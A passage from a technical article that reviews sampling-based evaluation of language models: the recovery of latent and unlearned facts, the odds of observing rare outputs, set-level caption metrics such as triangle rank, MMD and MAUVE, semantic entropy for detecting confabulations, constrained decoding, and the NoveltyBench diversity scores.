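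Lucky guesses can't explain most of the latent facts. The catalog has 18,961 entries, so 50 random guesses per term would find the right code for about 2 of the 800 terms, while the overall learning rate of 71.9% implies that roughly 60 facts were latent. But the average learning time of 1.0 epoch suggests that the latent group included facts the model already answered correctly under greedy decoding, which would exaggerate the difference in speed.

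In a second experiment, the model was trained on some codes from a catalog of gene functions and tested on others. Only 22 of the 379 untrained facts became correct, but latent facts were far more likely to do so than the rest. The estimated ratio was 13.7, with a wide 95% interval of 4.4 to 42.6.

These experiments concern learning, but they suggest that facts that still appear in occasional samples after unlearning may be easy to restore. Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) found that several unlearned models recovered much of the forgotten news after 75 steps of training on a small part of it. They didn't test whether the facts that had appeared in samples came back first.

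### The chance of seeing a rare output

The pass@k formula also gives the chance that a rare output appears at least once. Hayes and colleagues use it to measure the risk that a model reproduces a memorized text. If a behavior occurs in 0.8% of runs, the chance of seeing it in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%, so two testers who each run the model 100 times could easily disagree about whether the behavior exists. A 95% chance of seeing it requires 373 runs. A tester who doesn't see the behavior in 100 runs can rule out only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

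The formula assumes that every run has the same probability of a leak, so an average over different questions can mislead. The retrained TOFU model leaked in 16.9% of samples on average. If every question had that rate, practically all would leak at least once in 128 samples. Only 62.2% did, because the leaks were concentrated in some of the questions. Similarly, a behavior with an average rate of 0.8% might occur every time for 8 prompts in 1,000 and never for the rest. Testing 100 randomly chosen prompts once each would reveal it about 55% of the time, but testing one randomly chosen prompt 100 times would almost always miss it.

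## Image captions compared as sets

An image captioning model writes a short description of a picture. As with translation, many wordings are acceptable, but good captions can also differ in content because people notice different details in the same photo. Some datasets include several human-written captions for each photo or video, so researchers can compare a set of a model's captions with a set written by people.

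### Five descriptions of one kitchen

*Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (Chan, Ni and colleagues, 2022) discusses a kitchen photo from MS-COCO, a collection with five human captions per image. One caption describes the woman's clothing as a red robe, another as a red flowered shawl. Only one mentions the man's jeans, and only one says he is cooking. In one he is looking at the woman, and in another they are both looking in the same direction.

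Ten samples from VLP, one of the best captioning models of the time by the usual scores, were all "A woman sitting in a kitchen next to a man." Chan and colleagues say that this caption keeps only what most or all of the human captions share. This is roughly right, since the woman, the man and the kitchen each appear in at least three of the five human captions, but VLP left out the table, which appears in four. The repetition must depend partly on the decoding settings, because VLP's captions varied at higher temperatures in a later experiment.

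### Why a bland caption scores well

The usual metrics compare a model's caption with each human caption and keep either the best match or the average. Both methods can favor a caption with no details.

Suppose everyone who captions a photo names the same three things and adds one detail, picked at random from ten. Let the distance between two captions be the number of items that appear in only one of them. A bland caption that names only the three shared things is at distance 1 from every human caption. A caption that adds a detail is at distance 0 from a human caption with the same detail and at distance 2 from any other. With five human captions, the chance that at least one has the same detail is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The expected distance from the detailed caption to the nearest human caption is about 0.59 × 2, or 1.18, so the bland caption is closer on average.

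With only five possible details, the detailed caption would have the lower expected distance, about 0.66. Averaging the distance over the human captions makes the problem worse. With ten details, the detailed caption's expected distance rises to 1.8, while the bland one's stays at 1.

Chan and colleagues call the caption with the lowest expected distance the mode, but nobody would write the bland caption here, so its probability among human captions is zero. The bland caption is instead a central output, like those that MBR decoding chooses.

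A sixth person's caption would also score 1.18 on average, so a model can outscore people with captions that contain less information. Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, report that the best captioning models had outscored people on the most popular metrics. But Chan and colleagues report that people tend to rate human captions higher.

### Variety without a comparison

CIDEr is a caption metric that counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. Wang and Chan found that models trained to raise their CIDEr scores had low diversity. To measure diversity, they calculated the CIDEr similarity between every pair of a model's captions and used singular value decomposition to split the results into topics. If r is the strongest topic's share of the total and there are m captions, the diversity score is −log_m(r). The score is 0 for ten identical captions, which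 have one topic (r = 1), and 1 for ten captions with nothing in common, which have ten equal topics (r = 1/10).

Ten unrelated sentences about other photos would also score 1, because this measure doesn't use the human captions. Wang and Chan therefore report accuracy separately, but the two measures tend to conflict. In *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019) generated ten captions for each of 5,000 images and scored them with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships in a caption with those in the human captions.

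| Method | Average SPICE | Best of ten | Distinct word pairs per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.194 | 0.283 | 0.26 |
| Sampling, T = 0.7 | 0.170 | 0.278 | 0.52 |
| Ancestral sampling | 0.133 | 0.247 | 0.71 |

Average SPICE had a correlation of −0.84 with the last column across all the methods tested. Some of the decline probably reflects real mistakes. For a photo of a bus, all five beam search captions describe it as stopped or parked, while one random sample describes it as pulling away from a train station. But SPICE also lowers a caption's score for a correct detail that no human caption mentions, so its average can't separate mistakes from useful variety.

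### Ranking the sides of triangles

Chan and colleagues wanted one score that reflects both accuracy and variety. They adapted a statistical test that Liu and Modarres (2011) proposed in *A triangle test for equality of distribution functions in high dimensions*. The resulting triangle-rank metric works as follows:

1. Choose a distance between two captions, such as 1 minus their METEOR score.
2. Form every triangle that has two captions from one set and one from the other. The sets are the model's captions and the human ones.
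3. In each triangle, find whether the side joining the two captions from the same set is the shortest, the middle or the longest.
4. Compute the shares of triangles with each result, s, m and l.
5. Add up how far these shares are from one third:

Q = |s − 1/3| + |m − 1/3| + |l − 1/3|

(The paper's own definition of the triangles puts all three captions in the model's set, which is a slip. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes them as in step 2.)

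If the model wrote exactly as people do, all three captions in a triangle would come from the same distribution, so the same-set side would have each rank a third of the time. Q is 0 when all three shares are 1/3. Its maximum is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, when the same-set side has the same rank in every triangle.

For example, suppose a model writes "A woman in a kitchen" and "A woman and a man in a kitchen", while two people write "A woman in a robe at a table" and "A man in jeans cooking in a kitchen with a woman". The distance is again the number of items that appear in only one caption. The model's captions are 1 apart, because only the second mentions the man, and the human captions are 6 apart. There are four triangles:

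| Triangle | Same-set side | Other sides | Rank of same-set side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both model captions, first human caption | 1 | 3 and 4 | Shortest |
| Both model captions, second human caption | 1 | 3 and 2 | Shortest |
| Both human captions, first model caption | 6 | 3 and 3 | Longest |
| Both human captions, second model caption | 6 | 4 and 2 | Longest |

The shares are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so Q = 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 2/3. Bland captions typically produce this pattern because they are close to one another and lie between the human captions.

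Two captions per set are too few for a reliable score. If the model had written "A woman at a table" and "A man in jeans cooking at a stove", which vary about as much as the human captions, Q would still be 2/3. Without ties, four triangles can't give a score below 1/3.

### What the triangle score favors

Larger sets reduce the noise, but the score can still be surprising. Suppose five people caption the earlier photo, which has three shared items and ten possible details, and each mentions a different detail. The table shows Q for four sets of five model captions. A side that ties for a rank counts towards every rank it could hold, as in Chan and colleagues' formula.

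| The model's five captions | Shortest | Middle | Longest | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shared items plus five details that the people didn't mention | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Captions of five unrelated photos, with no items in common | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.33 |
| The bland caption five times | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| A caption with all ten details, five times | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

In the first row, the model varies as people do and gets a perfect score, as Chan and colleagues wanted. But captions of the wrong photos do better than an accurate caption repeated five times. Exact ties are part of the reason, and if small differences broke them at random, the second row would also score 0.67. Even then, completely wrong captions would do no worse than bland ones. Ranks record which side is longer but not by how much, so captions that are slightly too far from the human ones can score the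 same as captions that have nothing to do with the photo.

The caption with every detail gets the worst possible score. Chan and colleagues point out that the standard metrics would also score such "omnibus" captions badly, because they are much longer than any single human caption. But someone who can't see the photo might well prefer an omnibus caption. *CIDEr* (2014) distinguishes how closely a caption resembles human ones from how much people like it, and notes that people comparing captions in pairs often favored longer sentences. The triangle score measures only how human-like a set of captions is.

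### Kernel and Fréchet distances

Other measures use a network such as BERT to turn each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that captions with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then compare the two sets of embeddings.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel K, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. If c and c′ are model captions and r and r′ are human ones, its square is

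MMD² = average K(c, c′) + average K(r, r′) − 2 × average K(c, r)

When the sets have the same distribution, captions are as similar between sets as within them, and the terms cancel. (Chan and colleagues' printed formula adds the last term, which must be an error, since similarity between the sets would then increase the distance.)

MMD can detect a lack of variety even when two sets have the same average embedding. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the model's captions are all at 0, and half of the human captions are at −1 and half at 1. With K = e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two embeddings, the average of K is 1 within the model's set, 0.568 within the human set and 0.607 between the two sets. Both sets have an average embedding of 0, but MMD² is 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35.

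The Fréchet distance fits a bell curve to each set and compares the curves. When each caption is represented by one number, the squared distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, which in the example is 0² + 1² = 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the method also has to estimate how they vary together. Five captions are far too few for this because they can vary in at most four independent directions.

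### Why MAUVE needs many references

MAUVE measures how far a model's texts as a whole differ from human ones. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, distinguish two faults. A model can produce texts that people would rarely write, and it can fail to produce texts that people do write. In its standard form, MAUVE works as follows:

1. Embed all the human and model texts and sort them together into k clusters.
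2. Compute H, the share of human texts in each cluster, and M, the share of model texts.
3. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λH + (1 − λ)M.
4. For each mixture, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergences KL(H‖R) and KL(M‖R). The first is Σ H log(H/R), summed over the clusters, and the second has M in place of H.
5. Plot the points (e^(−KL(H‖R)), e^(−KL(M‖R))) and measure the area under the curve.

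The area is 1 when H and M are identical and shrinks as they diverge. Comparing each distribution with a mixture keeps the divergences finite when a cluster contains texts from only one source.

With five human captions, the shares in H can only be multiples of a fifth, and an empty cluster may simply mean that nobody happened to write such a caption. Pillutla and colleagues bound the expected error of a related score, which runs from 0 to 1. With n texts per source, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

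√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

More clusters reduce the last term but increase the others. With 5,000 texts and 17 clusters, the sum is about 0.12. With five texts, the best choice is two clusters, and the sum is still about 1.5, which is more than the whole range of the score.

Chan and colleagues criticize MAUVE for this weakness and for being slow. On MS-COCO, with five human and ten model captions per image, MAUVE took almost five hours, compared with about four minutes for the METEOR version of the triangle metric. Pooling the captions of all the images would supply enough texts, but it would miss captions attached to the wrong photos, as would the statistics that Eikema and Aziz used for translations.

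MAUVE also depends on its embedding. Pillutla and colleagues found that most language models provide a suitable one, but that embeddings based on matching character strings missed expected differences in quality. They recommend MAUVE partly because it agreed with human judgments of open-ended text, a task that has far more reference texts than captioning.

### Testing metrics by their sensitivity

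In *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022) note that there was no standard way to test metrics that compare collections of text. Chan and colleagues tested their metrics by how well the metrics distinguished model captions from human ones. For each image or video, they computed a metric between the two sets of captions, then pooled the captions and recomputed the metric for every way of dividing the pool into two sets. The p-value is the share of divisions with a result at least as extreme as the original. They combined the p-values across images or videos with a harmonic mean.

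With one model caption per image, none of the standard metrics showed a significant difference, and the lowest p-value was 0.41. Chan and colleagues conclude that one caption is not enough, but no metric could have reached significance on MS-COCO. They compared one model caption with four human ones, and there are only five ways to pick one caption out of five. If the test keeps the original set sizes when it regroups the captions, as is usual, the p-value can't be below 1/5. The videos had 19 human captions each, which lowers the limit only to 1/20.

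All of these metrics became more sensitive with more captions. For the video captioning model O2NA, Chan and colleagues compared up to seven captions with ten human ones. They report that the triangle version of METEOR was 162% more sensitive than METEOR averaged over the captions, and that the triangle version of CIDEr gained 49.3%. They don't define these percentages, but their plots show logarithms of p-values. If the 162% compares these logarithms, a p-value of 0.1 with METEOR would correspond to about 0.002 with the triangle version. O2NA wasn't designed to produce several captions, and Chan and colleagues had to modify it to sample, so its captions may have been unusually easy to tell from human ones.

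MAUVE did poorly with five captions per set. Its log p-value for CLIPCap, another image captioning model, was −0.40, compared with −2.56 for averaged METEOR. This estimate is rough because it uses only 100 samples.

Chan and colleagues also compared human captions with other human captions of the same image or video. As they had hoped, none of the metrics they tested this way showed a significant difference. But this is weak support for the triangle metric, because dividing the pool in every possible way controls false alarms for any metric, even a useless one. High sensitivity doesn't show that a metric is useful either. If a model never ended its captions with a period and people usually did, a metric that only counted periods would be very sensitive and would also show no significant difference between human captions.

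In another, more informative experiment, they built sets of ten captions for each video by mixing human captions of that video with human captions of other videos, and varied how many were distinct. METEOR changed only with the number of correct captions, while its triangle version changed with both correctness and variety. This shows that the triangle version moves in the intended direction when the faults are known, but not how much variety should count relative to correctness.

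The triangle test also has a weaker theoretical basis than the MMD test. A test is consistent if, given enough data, it is practically certain to detect any difference between two distributions. Banerjee and Ghosh (2022), in *On High Dimensional Behaviour of Some Two-Sample Tests Based on Ball Divergence*, list the MMD test as consistent but say that nobody had yet proved this for the triangle test.

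### Two models that change places

VLP did better than CLIPCap on the standard metrics. On the triangle version of METEOR, which compares sets of captions, VLP also led at low temperatures, but CLIPCap led at higher ones. Plain METEOR scores fell steadily for both models as the temperature rose, so the lowest temperature always scored best on that metric.

Chan and colleagues' explanation is that VLP writes better captions at low temperatures but becomes less fluent as its captions vary more. They didn't measure fluency separately, so this remains a guess. VLP's captions might instead have become less accurate, or might still have varied less than people's. Whatever the cause, a test at one temperature would have ranked one model higher without showing that the ranking depended on temperature.

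Chan and colleagues also compared decoding methods on a third model, a video captioner called TVT. Greedy decoding and beam search had the best METEOR scores but matched the human sets relatively badly. The poor match was largely a result of the experiment's design, since they represented each of these methods by ten copies of one caption. Among the sampling methods, nucleus sampling stayed fairly close to the human captions at higher temperatures. Its settings also removed all but the 20 most probable tokens at each step, so its captions weren't ancestral samples.

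### The missing comparison with people

Chan and colleagues did not compare their scores with human judgments. One of their two reasons is that people are poor at judging the distance in meaning between two distributions. Their source is a dissertation in a 1980 collection on bilingual education, which is weak support for a claim about image captions. People could also compare the models without judging that distance, by looking at five captions from each and saying which set gave them a better idea of the photo, or by rating how varied each set was.

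The second reason is that metrics such as METEOR and CIDEr already agree well with human judgment, and the triangle method leaves their distances unchanged. But that agreement concerns single captions. In the test that *CIDEr-R* (2021) uses, for example, people saw one caption and chose which of two others was more similar to it, and their choices don't show how to score a set. Chan and colleagues also start their own argument from the fact that these metrics rank human captions below model captions that people like less.

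METEOR's agreement with human judgments does not necessarily carry over to its triangle version either, because the two metrics rank VLP and CLIPCap differently at higher temperatures. No one asked people which ranking they agree with there, so they might agree with METEOR and disagree with the triangle score.

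## Short factual answers grouped by meaning

The question "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, so a model's mode might seem a good summary of what it knows. But the model can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and it has to divide its probability among these wordings. To find out how sure a model is of a fact, researchers therefore sample several answers and group them by meaning. (For open-ended chat, some researchers instead group answers that would serve a user equally well.)

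### How wording can hide knowledge or flatter a model

Suppose a model gives "London" a probability of 0.28 and gives each of four ways of saying Paris, the correct answer, 0.18. The most probable output is "London", although the four Paris answers total 0.72. The model would fail a test of its most probable output, even though most random samples would be correct.

The split can also help a model. When the wrong answers are scattered, like the ten guesses in the PLAN and GUESS example, the mode can be right even though most samples are wrong.

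Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, reports what may be a real case. Krestnikov trained small models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. In the other, a single false rule produced the errors for each type of problem, so only one wrong solution was possible. The correct solution's share, in the table below, is its probability divided by the total for the correct solution and every possible wrong one. These are the results for models with 12 million parameters:

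| Errors in the training data | Correct solution's share | Problems solved by greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.6% | 46.7% |
| From one false rule | 45.8% | 31.7% |

The models trained on random errors assign less probability to the correct solution but solve more problems. Krestnikov points out that greedy decoding can produce the correct answer when the remaining probability is spread across many wrong ones.

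These figures don't prove that this happened. The shares come from training problems and the greedy results from separate test problems, and the two shares count different numbers of wrong solutions. Even without any splitting, the 31.6% and 46.7% could both occur. If the correct solution had just over half of the probability on 46.7% of problems and none on the rest, its average share would be only about 23%.

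Another of Krestnikov's experiments shows the effect of splitting more clearly. A common test asks whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. With one false rule, the smallest models passed this test 47.0% of the time. With two false rules, chosen at random for each problem, they passed 79.1% of the time. The correct solution's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The pass rate rose only because the wrong solutions split their probability between them.

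### Building semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The later version works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
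2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If each of the two implies the other, put the new answer in that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of these totals, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the total for group c.

Two answers are grouped only if each implies the other, because one-way implication would group "Paris" with the less specific "a city in France". A separate language model judges each pair, and its input includes the question because the word "Paris" makes no claim without it.

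For example, suppose a model gives five wordings a probability of 0.2 each: "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris", "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France". The entropy over strings is

−5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = ln 5 ≈ 1.61

All five answers belong to one group, which has a probability of 1, so the entropy over meanings is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If the model had named five different cities instead, both entropies would be ln 5.

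Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. But their printed estimator, which they describe as unbiased, averages −ln P(c) over the groups with equal weight and would give 1.20 here. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, as in step 4.

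Both papers often use the average log-probability per token in place of the total to offset the effect of length. When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues instead use the share of samples in each group, and they found that this discrete version worked about as well.

The sampling settings affect the result. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, because answers were less accurate at higher temperatures and varied too little at lower ones. A randomized form of beam search gave less varied answers, and the resulting scores were worse at predicting mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but excluded improbable tokens. Both teams therefore measured the entropy of an adjusted distribution rather than the model's own.

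### How well the score predicts mistakes

Nobody can check directly whether an entropy is correct, so researchers test whether it is higher for questions the model gets wrong. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every wrong answer has a higher entropy than every right one.

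Kuhn and colleagues used versions of OPT, an open model from Meta, with up to 30 billion parameters. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828, against 0.802 for entropy over strings. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. These gains are small, and the one on CoQA nearly disappeared when an answer had to match the reference exactly to count as right.

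Simply counting the groups also worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

Farquhar and colleagues found a much larger advantage with answers of a full sentence. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and elementary math. GPT-4 decided whether each answer was right. These are the averages over the 30 combinations:

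| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

Grouping probably helped more here because sentences can vary in wording much more than the one- or two-word answers of TriviaQA. Even so, an AUROC of 0.790 means that the wrong answer has lower entropy than the right one in about one comparison in five.

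### Whether the groups are right

The grouping depends on the model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 examples from each dataset by hand, and the model's judgments matched their labels on 92.7% of the examples from TriviaQA and about 95% of those from CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words, and agreement fell to 61% in a sample of 100.

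A judge that is right 92.7% of the time can still distort many scores. If ten answers all mean the same thing, grouping them together takes nine correct judgments. If errors are independent, the judge would wrongly separate at least one answer about half the time. One separated answer in ten gives an entropy of 0.33 in the discrete version, the same as if the model had given London a 10% probability of being the capital. The true rate of such errors is probably lower, because many short answers are identical and easy to match.

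The judge can also be correct but too strict for the purpose. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998, and another gave only 1998. The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

### Meanings that ten samples miss

Ten samples can also miss some of the meanings a model would produce, which makes the discrete estimate too low on average. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If many meanings turned up only once, the samples probably missed others.

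Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three of the ten answers are alone in their groups, so the method estimates that the observed meanings cover 1 − 3/10, or 70%, of the probability. Dividing the five observed meanings by 0.7 gives an estimated total of about seven meanings.

To correct the entropy, the standard version of the method multiplies each group's share p by the coverage C. It then divides each group's term by the chance of seeing that meaning at all in n samples:

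corrected entropy = −Σ Cp ln(Cp) / [1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ]

In the example, the entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.81. McCabe and colleagues' own version can also estimate the number of meanings from how strongly the answers imply one another.

They tested it on five models and four sets of questions, using the entropy from 100 samples as the reference. Their correction reduced the error in all 20 combinations. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error across the five models fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. But the reference is itself an estimate and may also miss rare meanings.

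In McCabe and colleagues' tests, two estimates of the number of meanings detected mistakes better than the corrected entropy did, so a better estimate of entropy isn't necessarily the best way to find wrong answers. Both also ranked above all but one of the other methods that need only the model's text.

### Mistakes the model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample.

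In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects four models' wrong answers to trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same as the wrong greedy answer. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing. On other errors, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92.

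This result follows almost directly from the definition. When every sample agrees, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a self-consistent error can never have higher entropy than a right answer. Tan and colleagues' more informative finding is that, across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If that continues, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of mistakes as models improve.

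Training data that repeat a mistake are a likely source of such errors. When 80% of the solutions in Krestnikov's training data followed one false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

Tan and colleagues consult a second model, because different models seldom make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on each model's internal activity while it processed the answer, then combined the two scores. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 with one model to 0.81–0.93 with two.

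Some of that improvement may come from using a more knowledgeable model to check the answers. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activity. The method also requires labeled answers for training and access to a model's internals, while semantic entropy requires neither.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on a single model. It divides the total uncertainty about meaning into the uncertainty within a given model, which is the semantic entropy, and the uncertainty about which model is right. Drawing more samples from the same model can make the estimate of semantic entropy more precise, but it can't measure the second part.

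### Cost and longer answers

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Comparing them means judging up to 45 pairs, each in both directions, but Kuhn and colleagues found that this took little computation because their judge was much smaller than the model under test. They also found no significant improvement from using more than ten answers.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, which removes the need for repeated sampling once the classifier is trained. Semantic entropy is low when the model makes the same mistake every time, so the classifier isn't trained to flag those mistakes.

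Two-way implication works badly for long answers, because one extra detail separates two answers that otherwise agree. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller judges of the kind used in 2023 often classed every pair of long sentences as different. When this happens, each answer has its own group, and the discrete entropy of ten answers is ln 10 regardless of their content.

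Ahmed and colleagues instead ask a large language model whether two answers are similar, and they put answers in the same group if a chain of similar answers connects them. This can produce the opposite mistake, since the two ends of a chain may have little in common. The results also depend heavily on which model judges similarity. They compared three judge models on 400 sets of 15 answers, and the correlations between judges were 0.31, 0.38 and 0.66. A correlation of 0.31 means that one judge's results account for about a tenth of the variation in another's, although the paper describes the measurements as consistent across judges.

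Farquhar and colleagues evaluate long answers by scoring each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the text into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim would answer, then answered each question three more times. A claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its six questions. Here two answers counted as the same if either implied the other and neither contradicted the other.

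This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. However, it requires much more computation because it generates 18 new answers per claim. The test was also small, covering 150 claims from 21 biographies.

Other successors replace the strict groups with degrees of similarity, which McCabe and colleagues criticize as harder to interpret. The basic idea has changed little. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from 2026, still describes confabulation as giving incompatible answers to the same question in separate samples.

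### One permitted wording per answer

Another way to deal with wording is to allow only one name for each possible answer. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. They built YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions from a database of facts that gives every person, place or thing a single official name taken from Wikipedia. For each question, their method retrieves a list of candidate names, such as every material in the database for a question about what something is made of. At each step, the model can choose only tokens that continue a name on the list.

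El Hamdani and colleagues scored answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gives. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official name exactly. With this method, Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. They conclude that ordinary decoding underestimates what models know.

The improvement could come from grading, because the model's answers were already right but worded differently, or from decoding, because the restriction led it to a different answer. A further experiment partly separates the two. Instead of a short list for each question, the model could choose from all 3.6 million names:

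| Permitted answers | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 32.3% | 20.8% |
| Any of 3.6 million names | 35.8% | 29.1% |
| Only candidates for the question | 46.0% | 33.0% |

For the larger model, 10.2 of the 13.7 points come from narrowing the candidates and the other 3.5 from fixing the names. The effect of narrowing is mostly due to decoding, and it helps the model because the short list rules out most wrong answers and is built from the same database as the right ones. Some of the effect may still be due to wording, because a list of broadcasters also excludes other things with nearly the same name. For the smaller model, most of the points (8.3 of 12.2) come from fixing the names.

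Even the points from fixing the names come only partly from grading, as El Hamdani and colleagues' examples show. Asked who first broadcast the series *Doom Patrol*, the unrestricted model named DC Universe but failed the exact match because it added that HBO Max came later. Asked for the language of an Indian television series, it wrongly answered Punjabi, an error that better grading would not have fixed. The restricted model correctly answered Hindi.

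Restricting a model to official names can also hide knowledge, because it discards the probability of other wordings instead of adding it to that of the official name. Suppose a model gives "PSG" a probability of 0.5, the official "Paris Saint-Germain FC" 0.05 and "FC Barcelona" 0.2. Grouping by meaning gives the Paris club 0.55, but the model would favor Barcelona if restricted to official names.

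Grading alone can make a large difference. El Hamdani and colleagues cite an earlier study of legal questions in which Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 7.8% to 60.1% when valid variations of the answer also counted as correct. They didn't regrade the unrestricted answers on YAGO-QA this way, so it's unknown how much of the 13.7 points was due to grading.

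## Open-ended chat and the number of different answers

People often ask chatbots for a story, a name or a recommendation, and many different answers would do. A tester who wants to know how many different answers a model gives needs more than one output. Zhang and colleagues, who had found that most benchmarks score one output per question, built NoveltyBench to count the different answers. On this benchmark, leading chatbots of 2024 and early 2025 repeated themselves a great deal, but three of them gave varied answers when the testers asked for another answer in the same conversation.

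### What counts as a different answer

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many correct answers, creative writing and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected prompts that allow several good answers, and its choices agreed with human labels on 85% of a sample of 100.

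Semantic entropy groups answers that have the same meaning. NoveltyBench instead uses functional equivalence, which counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer.

Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. (An appendix gives 71.0%, but both passages report an F1 score of 0.811, which is possible with 21 errors in 100 and not with 29.) The benchmark then groups answers as follows:

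1. Sample ten answers to the prompt independently, at a temperature of 1.
2. Compare each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing group.
3. Put the answer in the first group that the classifier judges equivalent. If no group matches, start a new one.

The classifier's errors can inflate the count of different answers. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers in 21% of comparisons, independently each time, ten equivalent answers would form about two groups on average instead of one.

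### Counting answers and valuing them

The simpler of the benchmark's two scores, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k samples. Its maximum is k, but that isn't always the right target. For example, ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die give about 8 different numbers on average (20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)).

The other score, utility_k, also takes quality into account. It imagines a user who looks at one answer, asks for another with probability p (the user's patience), and gains nothing from a repeat:

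utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × new_i × u_i

The sum runs over the k answers. The term new_i is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and u_i is the answer's quality from 1 to 10, based on a reward model's score. NoveltyBench sets p to 0.8 and k to 10, so the fraction in front is 0.2/(1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.224. If all ten answers are copies of one perfect answer, only the first counts, and the score is 0.224 × 10, or about 2.24.

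| Ten answers | distinct_10 | utility_10 |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect answer, ten times | 1 | 2.24 |
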